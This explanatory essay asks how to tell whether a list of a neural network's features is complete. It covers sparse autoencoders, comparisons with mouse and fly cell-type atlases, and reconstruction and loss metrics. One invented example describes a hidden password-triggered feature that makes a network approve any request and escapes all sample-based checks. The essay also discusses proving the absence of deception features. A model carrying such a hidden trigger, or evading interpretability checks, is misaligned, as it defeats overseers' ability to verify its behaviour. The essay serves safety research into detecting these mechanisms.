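# How to tell whether a list of a neural network's parts is complete

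## What an inventory of a network's parts is, and what would make it complete

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by what happens inside it. This is needed because people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A common approach is to draw up an inventory. Researchers list the network's parts, describe what each part responds to and what it affects, and try to explain the whole network from the list.

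A partial inventory has many uses, but some of the things people most want, such as assurance that a model has no hidden mechanism of a certain kind, require a complete one. The field has no agreed way to tell when an inventory is complete, partly because "complete" can mean several things, and a list can be complete in one sense and badly incomplete in another.

### What there is to list

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each point in the layers, it computes a vector of numbers for the token, called the activation. In a large model, this vector has thousands of entries. In some layers each entry is the output of a single neuron, so the obvious inventory would list each neuron.

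An inventory that lists individual neurons explains very little, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

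The usual alternative is to look for directions in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this text is in French", as a direction. The activation is then roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that this format suits neural networks because most of their arithmetic is linear and a later layer can pick out a direction in one step. The idea remains a hypothesis, and some models appear to represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes a plane rather than a single direction.

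A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more than *n* features by letting their directions overlap a little. This is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the trained network stored the two most important ones and lost the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also produces a faint trace of its neighbours. Rare features seldom coincide, though, and a nonlinear step can filter out most of the traces.

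Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they may seem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions do not overlap.

Superposition removes the one easy way to know when an inventory is complete. If every feature had its own neuron, a researcher could list the features by listing the neurons, as Elhage and colleagues point out. With superposition, features can lie along directions that are only *almost* at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer's size puts no useful limit on how many features it might hold.

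Features are the most common entries in such lists, and the other two kinds are circuits and parameter components. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. It needs to cover only that behaviour, so it has its own standard for what counts as missing. A parameter component is a piece of the network's weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed from one input to the next. Researchers choose these pieces so that they add up to the original weights.

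### How a sparse autoencoder produces a list

The standard tool for listing features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to understand. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation *x* into a long row of numbers:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Each *i* is one entry of the dictionary, or latent. The vector *e<sub>i</sub>* and the offset *b<sub>i</sub>* come from training, and the ReLU sets every negative result to zero, so that most latents are inactive on most inputs. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation out of the latents that remain:

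$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction that belongs to latent *i*, *c* is a fixed offset, and *F*, the number of latents, is the width of the dictionary. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make this loss small on average:

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes activity, with a weight λ that the researchers set. The penalty includes the length of *d<sub>i</sub>* because otherwise training could halve every *f<sub>i</sub>* and double every *d<sub>i</sub>*, which would halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this version to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Several later designs control sparsity in other ways, for instance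 by keeping only a fixed number of the largest latents.

A toy case shows what the usual statistics measure. Suppose the activations have two entries and the dictionary has four latents, named for their directions: "right" (1, 0), "up" (0, 1), "left" (−1, 0) and "down" (0, −1). The encoder uses the same four vectors with an offset of −0.5, *c* is zero, and λ is 0.1. For the activation (2.0, 0.3), the "right" latent is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the other three are negative, so they are set to zero. The rebuilt activation is (1.5, 0), which leaves a residual of (0.5, 0.3) and a loss of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.49.

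Three more inputs, (0, 1.5), (−1.0, 1.0) and (1.2, 0.9), activate one, two and two latents respectively. The dictionary's width is 4, and its L0, the average number of latents active per input, is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1.5 across the four inputs. The "down" latent was never active. If it stays inactive over a long run of data, it counts as dead, and only three of the dictionary's four latents are in use.

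In a large dictionary, the number of latents in use can be far smaller than the total. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Sonnet's middle layer. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents, respectively, stayed inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary. Training technique accounts for part of this. Shi and colleagues report that the share of dead latents can reach 90% in wide dictionaries, and that one recipe held it to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Neither the width nor the number of live latents is a count of the network's features, because whoever trains the SAE picks the width, and the number of live latents depends on how well the training went.

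Many papers call the latents themselves "features". This is convenient, but it assumes that each latent matches something in the network.

### Four meanings of "complete"

The loss above has terms for rebuilding activations and for keeping few latents active, but none for finding every feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend distinguishing three results: how well a dictionary rebuilds the activations, how well it recovers structure that researchers know independently, and how well it preserves the model's behaviour. Each corresponds to a sense in which a list might be complete, and a fourth sense concerns inputs that nobody has tried.

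A list accounts for the *activity* if its parts add up to the activations the network produces, with little left over. It accounts for the *behaviour* if the network gives the same outputs when researchers replace its activations with those rebuilt from the list. It contains *every item* if it includes every part of the relevant kind in the network. It holds on *unseen inputs* if it still accounts for activity and behaviour on data not used to make or check it.

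An invented example shows how these can differ. A network has ten features in one layer, all at right angles, so there is no superposition. Researchers study it using a million English sentences.

- Feature 1 is large and makes up 50% of the variance of the activations, but no later layer reads it.
- Features 2 to 8 make up 7% each, and later layers use all of them.
- Feature 9 makes up only 1%. It is active on half the sentences, and the network answers "yes" when it is active and "no" when it is not.
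- Feature 10 is active only on sentences that contain a certain password, and it makes the network approve whatever the sentence requests. No sentence in the sample contains the password.

Four lists that the researchers might end up with do very differently on the four tests:

| List | Activity in the sample | Behaviour in the sample | Items found | Unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1–8 | 99% of variance | Wrong answer on half the sentences | 8 of 10 | Fails |
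| Features 2–9 | 50% of variance | Same as the original | 8 of 10 | Fails on the password |
| Features 1–9 | 100% of variance | Same as the original | 9 of 10 | Fails on the password |
| All ten, with an encoder for feature 4 that works only on English | 100% of variance | Same as the original | 10 of 10 | Fails on Russian |

The first list scores very well on variance but gets half the answers wrong. The second scores poorly on variance, although the network's behaviour on the sample doesn't depend on anything the list omits. The third is the worrying one, because it scores perfectly on everything the researchers can measure. They would discover feature 10 only by using different data or a different method, such as examining the weights. The fourth shows that a list containing every feature can still fail on new data if the method for detecting one of them stops working there.

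The test for every item is also harder to apply to a real network than to the invented one, whose ten features exist by stipulation. In a real network, someone must first decide what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If a feature is any function of the input, there are far too many, and mixtures such as "cat plus car" count as much as "cat". If a feature is a property that people can understand, the list could be complete and still omit whatever people do not yet understand, which might be what matters in a safety inquiry. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and a researcher with one network of a fixed size cannot simply look up what a larger one would do.

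Templeton and colleagues thought their list was probably orders of magnitude short of all the features in Sonnet. They had no estimate of the total and did not know how they would tell if they had reached it.

Their results on unseen inputs were more encouraging. They trained their dictionaries on text alone, none of it in the chat format in which people use the model. Many latents, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, still responded to pictures of the things they responded to in text. That is good evidence that parts already on a list can carry over to very different data. It has little bearing on feature 10 in the invented network, where the problem on new inputs comes from a part that was never on the list.

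### Why claims of absence need a complete list

Completeness matters most for claims that a network has *no* feature of some kind, because a researcher can establish such a claim only by knowing that the search covered everything. Showing that a feature exists only requires finding it. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Sonnet, and that result holds regardless of the millions of latents they never examined and the features their dictionary missed. Elhage and colleagues describe a full enumeration of features as a "universal quantifier" over the units of a network's computation, which would let researchers make statements that begin with "all" or "no". They saw it as a promising route to confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, and as a way to catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Barez and colleagues warn that safety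 guarantees based on an incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

Finding a feature once is enough to claim that it is present, but what the finding establishes depends on the test used. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the lowest level, some procedure can predict the property better with the activations than without them. At higher levels, researchers have identified the direction itself, or have shown that changing it changes the output by the route they proposed. At the highest level, an explanation in terms of features correctly predicts the results of experiments that were not used to develop it. Meeting a lower level does not guarantee meeting a higher one. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and for power-seeking in Sonnet, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

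A search, on the other hand, can fail for several reasons besides the feature's absence. One is that the search method cannot detect the way the feature is encoded. Shi and colleagues describe a case where two features share a single dimension. Each has the value 1 with a small probability *p* and is otherwise 0, and the activation is the first minus the second. A positive activation means that the first feature is present, and a negative one means that the second is. The only ambiguous case is the rare one where both are present and cancel out. If *p* is 1%, a simple nonlinear read-out recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, but the best linear read-out recovers only 50%, however rare the features become. A researcher who relied on linear probes, which are simple predictors trained on labelled examples, would therefore get a middling score for each feature even though the activation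 determines it almost perfectly.

Another explanation is that the dictionary is too small, or holds the information in some other form. Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, and tens of streets in many of them, but the 34-million-latent dictionary had identifiable features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A missing latent does not prove that the rebuilt activations lack the information, because several broader latents can together specify a narrow concept. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" are together enough to specify New York City. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise caution that a single inactive latent does not prove that the information is absent.

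It is also unclear which absence is worth proving. In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues remark that "there is no deceptive-behaviour feature" is not quite the statement they want to prove. A model that represents the world also has to represent bad behaviour, for example to understand a novel. They suggest aiming for something subtler, such as showing that none of the features for deception takes part in certain circuits. This changes what the list has to cover, but researchers would still need to have found every feature for deception.

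Narrower claims of absence need less support. In the invented network, the list of features 1 to 9 accounts for all the activity in the sample, so it supports the claim that no tenth feature influenced an answer on those million sentences. It doesn't support the claim that the network has no response to a password, because the network might receive inputs that aren't in the sample. For a model in public use, a sample leaves out many of the inputs it might receive.

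### Whether there is one right list

A list of a network's parts would be complete in the strongest sense if it were what Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a canonical set of units. Such a set is unique (there is only one correct version), complete (it contains every item) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). Much early work on SAEs rested on the hope that a wide enough dictionary would converge on such a set, the network's "true features".

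Researchers dispute whether any network has a canonical set. Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did not take a side, though they thought the appearance of similar features in different models supported the first view. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths and concluded that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical set. They said they were uncertain whether one exists.

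If there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, whether a list includes every part depends on the rule for what counts as one part. Similarly, the number of peaks in a mountain range depends on how deep a dip between two summits must be for them to count separately, and surveyors have to choose that depth. Once they agree on it, they can check whether a list of peaks is complete. An inventory of features could be complete in the same way, relative to a stated rule. Two laboratories with different rules could then produce complete lists of very different lengths for the same network.

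## How censuses of brain cells judge that few types are missing

Neuroscientists have been listing types of brain cell for much longer than interpretability researchers have been listing the parts of neural networks, and both have to decide what counts as one part. Neuroscientists have a great advantage because each cell is a separate physical object, so they can count cells before they know what types there are. This makes several tests of completeness possible, though the results depend heavily on how finely the researchers divide the cells into types.

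### From tissue to a list of types

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted the cells of the adult mouse brain into 5,322 clusters, each a group of cells that use similar genes. Researchers hope each cluster matches a cell type, much as they hope each latent matches a feature, but in both cases the match sometimes fails.

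The team cut the brains of 317 mice into regions, separated the tissue into single cells, and measured the RNA in about 7.0 million of them, which is about 5% of the number of cells in one mouse brain. Cells make RNA copies of the genes they are using, and the result for each cell is a row of numbers, one per gene.

Much of this data was unusable. Some cells had broken open, and some records were doublets, where the equipment had measured two cells as one. Bad records can add types to a census that don't exist. For example, a doublet of two ordinary cells looks like a rare type halfway between them. Yao and colleagues dropped 43% of the cells sequenced with one version of the kit and 29% of those sequenced with the other. They later removed whole clusters that looked like noise, which left about 4.0 million cells.

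An algorithm then divided the cells into groups, divided each group again, and continued until no further split passed a fixed test. The test required any two clusters to differ in at least eight genes. A gene counted only if it was active in at least 40% or 50% of the cells in one cluster (depending on the kit) and the share of cells with it active in the other cluster was less than 30% of that share. This test plays the same role as the surveyors' rule about how deep a dip must be to separate two peaks. Some clusters of supporting cells and hindbrain neurons still looked too mixed, so the team clustered those cells again with a looser threshold.

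Yao and colleagues next mapped where each cluster is found in the brain. They used MERFISH, which makes RNA molecules visible in thin slices of brain, so the cells stay in place. They imaged RNA from 500 genes in about 4.3 million cells and gave each cell the label of the cluster it most resembled. The resulting map had what they call "holes", where cells matched the list poorly because their types were not on it. The missing types were mostly in the midbrain and hindbrain, where some neurons rarely survive separation from the tissue. The team filled the gaps by measuring RNA from cell nuclei instead of whole cells, and added 31 clusters from 1,687 nuclei.

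Finally, the team grouped the clusters into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes. They named most subclasses by location, main chemical messenger and sometimes a characteristic gene. For example, the cells in "Pineal Crx Glut" are in the pineal gland, use the gene *Crx* and release glutamate. The upper levels depend a good deal on human judgement, because the algorithm proposed 48 classes and 240 subclasses and the researchers revised these by eye.

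### What the rise to 6,721 clusters means

In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023), a second team measured RNA from 4.4 million nuclei and found 4,998 clusters (5,030 in the released data). In 2025, the Allen Institute, which had produced the first atlas, pooled the two datasets and reclustered the combined data to make a consensus list.

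| | 2023 atlas | 2025 consensus | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells and nuclei | 4.0 million | 7.7 million | 89% |
| Classes | 34 | 43 | 26% |
| Subclasses | 338 | 414 | 22% |
| Supertypes | 1,201 | 1,386 | 15% |
| Clusters | 5,322 | 6,721 | 26% |

So the first count was not final, even though the institute used the same clustering strategy both times. It is harder to tell how many types the first atlas missed, because the count can rise for different reasons.

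The new data might contain types that were absent from the first sample, which is plausible because the two teams concentrated on different parts of the brain. Evan Macosko, who led the second team, said in The Transmitter's *Landmark atlases flag 5,000 cell types across mouse brain* that the first atlas had more data from the cerebral hemispheres and the second had more from regions such as the brainstem. But more data also lets the same rule split a cluster that previously had too few cells to show a clear difference. The cells in such a cluster were already on the first list, under a broader heading. We can't tell from the totals how much of the rise comes from new types and how much from splitting. The nine extra classes could be big omissions from the first list, since classes differ from each other much more than clusters do, or they could come from regrouping.

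The count shows some signs of levelling off. The two original lists had 10,352 clusters between them, so the merged list would probably have been far longer if the lists had little in common. Also, 89% more data produced only 26% more clusters. *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier surveys of 500,000 to 700,000 cells had found several hundred types. Between those surveys and the 2023 atlases, then, the count grew about as fast as the sample or faster. The trend is only weak evidence, since the methods changed along with the sample sizes.

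### Whether new types stop appearing

A more direct check is a saturation curve, which plots the number of types found against the number of cells sampled. If the curve flattens, sampling more cells in the same way will reveal few new types.

Langlieb and colleagues estimated that they had reached "90% saturation of cell type discovery". They assumed that there were 19 rare types, each making up 0.0024% of the nuclei. The 90% is the chance that a sample would include at least 81 nuclei of every one of these types, not the share of types they had found. At that frequency, their full dataset would contain about 105 nuclei of each type on average. The chance of getting at least 81 is then about 99.4% for a single type, and 0.994<sup>19</sup>, or about 89%, for all 19.

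The figure therefore shows that the sample was large enough to include types of that frequency or higher. It doesn't estimate how many types are missing, because the calculation leaves out rarer types. The assumed frequency matches that of the rarest type the team tried to place in the tissue, and it did this only for clusters of at least 100 nuclei.

According to the methods section of *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, each round of clustering also discarded any group smaller than the square root of the number of nuclei in that round. For a round with 5.9 million nuclei, the cut-off is about 2,400. The procedure discarded roughly 100,000 nuclei, or 1.6% of the total. Many may have been debris, but 100,000 nuclei would be enough for a thousand types of 100 each.

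Very rare types would be hard to find in the first atlas too. Suppose a type has 40 cells per mouse brain. A 5% sample would include two of them on average, and about one would survive quality control. The clustering needed at least four cells to recognise a cluster, and the chance of getting four is only about 3%. For a type with 200 cells, it is about 83%. (These figures assume even sampling, whereas the team dissected region by region and deliberately collected extra neurons.)

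Nobody knows how many mouse cell types are that small, but the fruit fly has many. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* reports new types in the fly's optic lobe, the part of its brain that handles vision, and most of them have 10 to 100 cells.

Two other results from Yao and colleagues are more reassuring. The cerebral cortex and related areas supplied far more cells but had fewer clusters than the hypothalamus, midbrain or hindbrain, so the number of clusters doesn't depend mainly on how many cells were sampled. The team also collected 1.1 million cells from mice during the dark phase of their daily cycle, when many genes change their activity. No cluster consisted only of dark-phase cells, so this large sample added no new types. This is good evidence that the list doesn't depend on the time of day.

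### Whether separate counts find the same types

Cell types shared by a species should recur across animals. In the first atlas, each cluster had cells from 2 to 266 mice, with a median of 14, and only 23 clusters had cells from fewer than four. Zhang and colleagues then imaged more than 1,100 genes in slices from four other brains and found 5,275 of the 5,322 clusters, or over 99%.

This is a weaker test of completeness than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues gave each cell a label from the existing list instead of clustering the cells from scratch. They could therefore confirm old types but not add new ones. Cells of any missing type would be among those that fitted no label well, and 26% of the cells fell short of the confidence threshold for a cluster. Some of these may belong to missing types, while others may just have noisy measurements or sit between two similar clusters.

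The better test is to compare lists that different teams made independently. French, Suresh and Gillis (2025) did this for the two 2023 atlases in *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*. They used MetaNeighbor, which hides the labels in one dataset and predicts them from the cells' similarity to labelled cells in another (*The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass*). Two clusters matched if each was the other's best counterpart. The 2,009 matched pairs covered 38% of the clusters in the first atlas and 40% in the second.

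Both atlases list about 5,000 types, but most entries on each list have no one-to-one match on the other. The similar totals therefore don't show that the brain has about 5,000 types or that both teams found nearly all of them. The matched clusters tend to be large in the second atlas, however, so they include 76% of its nuclei, compared with 50% of the cells in the first.

The matches look real. French and colleagues didn't use location to find them, yet the centres of matched clusters were on average 0.43 mm apart in the brain, compared with 0.95 mm for the next-best candidates. But the data made it hard to tell a cluster from its closest relative. The average score for distinguishing the best match from the runner-up was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

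A cluster may go unmatched because one team split a group of cells that the other left whole, or because the two drew the boundary in different places, and not only because one team missed a type. French and colleagues suspect that many of the small clusters result from splitting too far. The teams agreed most in regions with little diversity, such as the cerebellum, and least in the hypothalamus, which has many similar types.

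Agreement is much better for broader groups. When Yao and colleagues held back a fifth of their cells at a time and tried to reassign them, the median accuracy was 98% for subclasses but 87% for clusters. French and colleagues cite an earlier study of the motor cortex that found 70 highly replicable types across seven datasets, but agreement fell as the divisions became finer. So a claim that few types are missing can be well supported for the 338 subclasses but doubtful for the 5,322 clusters.

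### Whether different measurements give the same types

Both atlases use RNA, so they could share its blind spots. If types are more than a product of the method, other properties of the cells should divide them in similar ways. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which types based on gene expression also had consistent shapes and electrical behaviour. For the fine clusters of the whole-brain atlas, though, the agreement with other measurements is loose. French and colleagues summarise three comparisons:

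- A study of chemical marks on DNA sorted cells into 4,673 groups. These had counterparts for 88% of the atlas's clusters, but only 145 pairs were one-to-one.
- A study of which stretches of DNA are open for use found 1,482 groups, with counterparts for about 20% of the clusters.
- A study of neurons that send fibres to the spinal cord found 76 types. They corresponded to 291 clusters, and none of the matches was one-to-one.

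Only 32 clusters had counterparts in all three studies, fewer than the 49 expected by chance. The spinal study covered a narrow set of neurons, so a small overlap is unsurprising. Excluding that study, 934 clusters had counterparts in both of the others, but 889 would be expected by chance. French and colleagues attribute part of the weak overlap to the other datasets, which may lack the depth to resolve such fine groups. Whatever the cause, these studies give little independent support for the exact number of clusters.

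### Counting every cell, and checking for gaps

The fly's visual system allows a stricter census. Researchers can slice a fly's brain, image it with electron microscopes and trace the neurons and their connections. Nern, Loesche and colleagues used this method in *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (2025) to reconstruct the right optic lobe of one male fly and assign its roughly 53,000 neurons to 732 types. They looked for groups whose members were more similar to each other in shape and connections than to any other neuron.

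Sampling is hardly an issue here, because the researchers can go through the neurons one by one until none is left. A few gaps remain at the edge of the imaged tissue, where the team estimated that about 2,777 cells from the outermost region and 459 light-sensing cells are missing.

About half of the 732 types are newly named, although anatomists had been cataloguing fly visual neurons for more than a century. Some of the new names come from splitting older types, but the earlier lists were clearly far from complete. The gap was hard to notice because a few types make up most of the cells. Sixty types account for about 75% of the neurons, so a list of only those types would cover most of the cells but leave out 92% of the types.

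Researchers can also check a list of visual neuron types without relying on a clustering rule, by looking at how each type's cells are spaced. An eye needs to process every part of the image, so many types of visual neuron spread evenly across the field of view, like tiles on a floor. Nern and colleagues describe this as a defining property of cells in the mammalian retina, where the mouse has more than 40 types of ganglion cell, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. If a supposed type leaves gaps, some of its cells may be missing or filed under another type, and if it covers the field twice, it may be two types.

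The fly neurons Pm2a and Pm2b look very similar, and their sizes overlap too much to tell them apart. When Nern and colleagues sorted them by their connections, they got two groups, each of which covered the whole visual field by itself. Randomly dividing a single type would have left many gaps in both halves, so the even coverage is good evidence for two types.

The fly's eye provides a second check of this kind. Its lenses form a hexagonal grid, and nearly every lens sits in front of a column of neurons that includes one cell from each of 15 types. The researchers can therefore look for columns with missing cells, and they found some, mostly along the edge. This check can reveal a missing cell of a known type, but not an unknown type. To check for unknown types, the researchers rely on having no neurons left that they couldn't assign to a type.

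### What carries over to neural networks

Several of these tests have counterparts for dictionaries of features. Researchers can train two dictionaries separately and count the latents that match one-to-one, or they can check whether latents found from activations also make sense in terms of their effects. They can also try a new kind of input, as Yao and colleagues did with mice in the dark, and see whether representing it takes new latents. The mouse atlases suggest that it's best to choose a second method with different weaknesses. Studies that separate whole cells could all agree with each other and still miss the fragile hindbrain neurons, which were found by studying slices and nuclei.

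Tiling can be used to check a list of a neural network's features only where something outside the network determines the full set of things those features should cover. For example, Templeton and colleagues looked for features for the London boroughs in Sonnet, and a map gives the complete list of boroughs. Most features have no comparable list to check against.

The biggest difference is that nobody can count features before classifying them. Zhang and colleagues knew how many cells they had, so they could say that 26% lacked a confident label. A researcher can count a network's neurons, weights or activations, but none of these is a population of features. The saturation curve also means something different, because a census adds cells and lets the clustering rule determine the number of types, whereas a researcher training an SAE sets the number of latents in advance.

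A cell also belongs to one type, while an activation is a mixture of many features. When a cell fits no type on the list, researchers can examine it individually, and a group of similar unmatched cells may well be a new type. The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to rebuild could contain one missing feature or dozens, or come from errors in the strength of features already on the list.

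Finally, a neuron is in the tissue whether or not it is active. If a mouse had a neuron that responded only to one rare smell, a census could find it even in an animal that had never met that smell, because the cell would still contain RNA and have connections. A feature appears in the activations only when an input activates it. The password feature in the invented network would not show up in ordinary sentences, however many were tested, although the weights that produce it would always be present. In this respect the fly's wiring diagram is closer to a list of a network's weights than to a dictionary of its features. The weights can all be counted, but unlike a fly's neurons, they aren't already divided into separate parts.

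## Measuring how much of the network's activity and behaviour the list accounts for

Nobody can count a network's features in advance, so researchers usually start with the two kinds of completeness they can measure directly: how much of the network's activity and how much of its behaviour a dictionary accounts for. Each measurement produces a percentage that is easy to misread.

### Rebuilding the activations

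The simplest measure is the mean squared error, which is the average squared length of the residual over *N* activations:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \|x_j-\hat{x}_j\|^2$$

Activations are much larger in some layers and models than in others, so this number means little by itself. Researchers therefore divide it by the error they would get by always guessing the mean activation, $\bar{x}$. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained:

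$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_j \|x_j-\hat{x}_j\|^2}{\sum_j \|x_j-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

A value of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the dictionary does no better than the constant guess. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same quantity as "normalized MSE".

For the four activations and four latents of the earlier toy dictionary, the squared errors are 0.34, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.50. The mean squared error is about 0.40 and the variance of the activations is about 1.49, so 27% of the variance is unexplained, even though the dictionary isn't missing any direction. About 94% of the error arises because every active latent is 0.5 too low, and the rest because the "up" latent doesn't activate when its direction is only weakly present. Unexplained variance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that features are missing.

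A very low error can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible activation, and so rebuild each one perfectly with a single active latent. Such a list would reveal no structure. Researchers therefore report the error together with L0, and *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for dictionaries, therefore treats a good trade-off between the two as necessary but not sufficient.

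Some papers also report cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the original and rebuilt activations and, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes, ignores their lengths. The toy dictionary returns values that are too low, but this would reduce its score much less on this measure.

### Running the network on the rebuilt activations

To measure how much of the network's behaviour the list accounts for, researchers replace the network's activations with the rebuilt ones and measure the cross-entropy loss. For each token, this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 5% gives 3.0.

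*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out a typical procedure. The researchers take 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that played no part in training the dictionary, and run the model on them three times:

1. They leave the model unaltered and record its average loss, *L*<sub>clean</sub>.
2. They set the activations at the dictionary's layer to zero and record *L*<sub>ablated</sub>.
3. They replace those activations with the rebuilt ones and record *L*<sub>rebuilt</sub>.

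The loss recovered is then

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{clean}}}$$

A score of 100% means the model predicts text as well as it did before, and 0% means it does no better than when the activations are ablated.

The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it can stay the same while the model's other predictions change. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" 50%, "London" 40% and "banana" 10%, and the model with the dictionary in place gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If the next word is "Paris", the loss is 0.69 in both cases. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence picks up the difference, because it compares the two whole distributions. With *P* for the original probabilities and *Q* for the new ones, it is

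$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

This comes to about 0.42 in the example, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Changes in loss can cancel out over many tokens, because the loss may rise on some and fall on others, but this measure can't cancel out that way. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* describes the SAEBench version as running from 0 for zero ablation to 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

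Neither measure tests whether the dictionary's directions are right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries whose directions had to stay near a random starting point did about as well on both measures as fully trained dictionaries.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Loss recovered depends on how much damage the ablation does, and different ablations do very different amounts. Suppose a model has to predict whether the next word is "yes" or "no", and each is correct half the time. Its activation is a single number *x*, which is 5 before "yes" and 3 before "no". The later layers turn this into a probability of "yes":

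$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-3(x-4)}}$$

Suppose an activation *x* is 5 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half, and a dictionary reconstructs these values as 4.5 and 3.5. The reconstruction leaves 25% of the variance in *x* unexplained. Zero ablation sets *x* to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average, 4.

| What the later layers receive | Loss | Score against zero ablation | Score against mean ablation |
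|---|---|---|---|
| Original (5 or 3) | 0.049 | 100% | 100% |
| Rebuilt (4.5 or 3.5) | 0.201 | 97% | 76% |
| Mean (always 4) | 0.693 | 89% | 0% |
| Zero (always 0) | 6.000 | 0% | Below zero |

The same dictionary scores 97% when the baseline is zero ablation and 76% when it is mean ablation. Mean ablation removes the information about the next word, so the model guesses evenly. Zero ablation damages the predictions much more, because the later layers never receive a 0 in normal use. A 0 pushes them so strongly towards "no" that the model is confidently wrong half the time. With zero ablation as the baseline, even a dictionary with no latents, which always returns the average, scores 89%.

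Shi and colleagues warn that scores based on zero ablation aren't comparable with scores based on mean ablation. Zero ablation is more common. *SAEBench*, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) all use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) use mean ablation in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*.

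Replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstructions tests whether the reconstructions are *sufficient* for a task. Makelov and colleagues also test whether they are *necessary*. They remove the reconstruction and add the residual to the mean activation, so that later layers receive $\bar{x} + (x-\hat{x})$. They then compare the damage with that of mean ablation. If the dictionary has captured everything the task needs, both interventions should do equal damage.

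In the yes-or-no example, the residual is +0.5 before "yes" and −0.5 before "no", so the later layers receive 4.5 or 3.5, exactly what they received from the dictionary. The loss is again 0.201, and removing the dictionary's part does only 24% of the damage of mean ablation. The dictionary scored 97% on the usual measure even though the part it left out gives the same loss, so a high score is not enough to show that nothing relevant remains outside the list.

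### Restating the loss as training compute

A model can also score near 100% and still lose much of its ability. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4. When they replaced the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model scored 98.2%, on a scale where setting the activations to zero scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%. But its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

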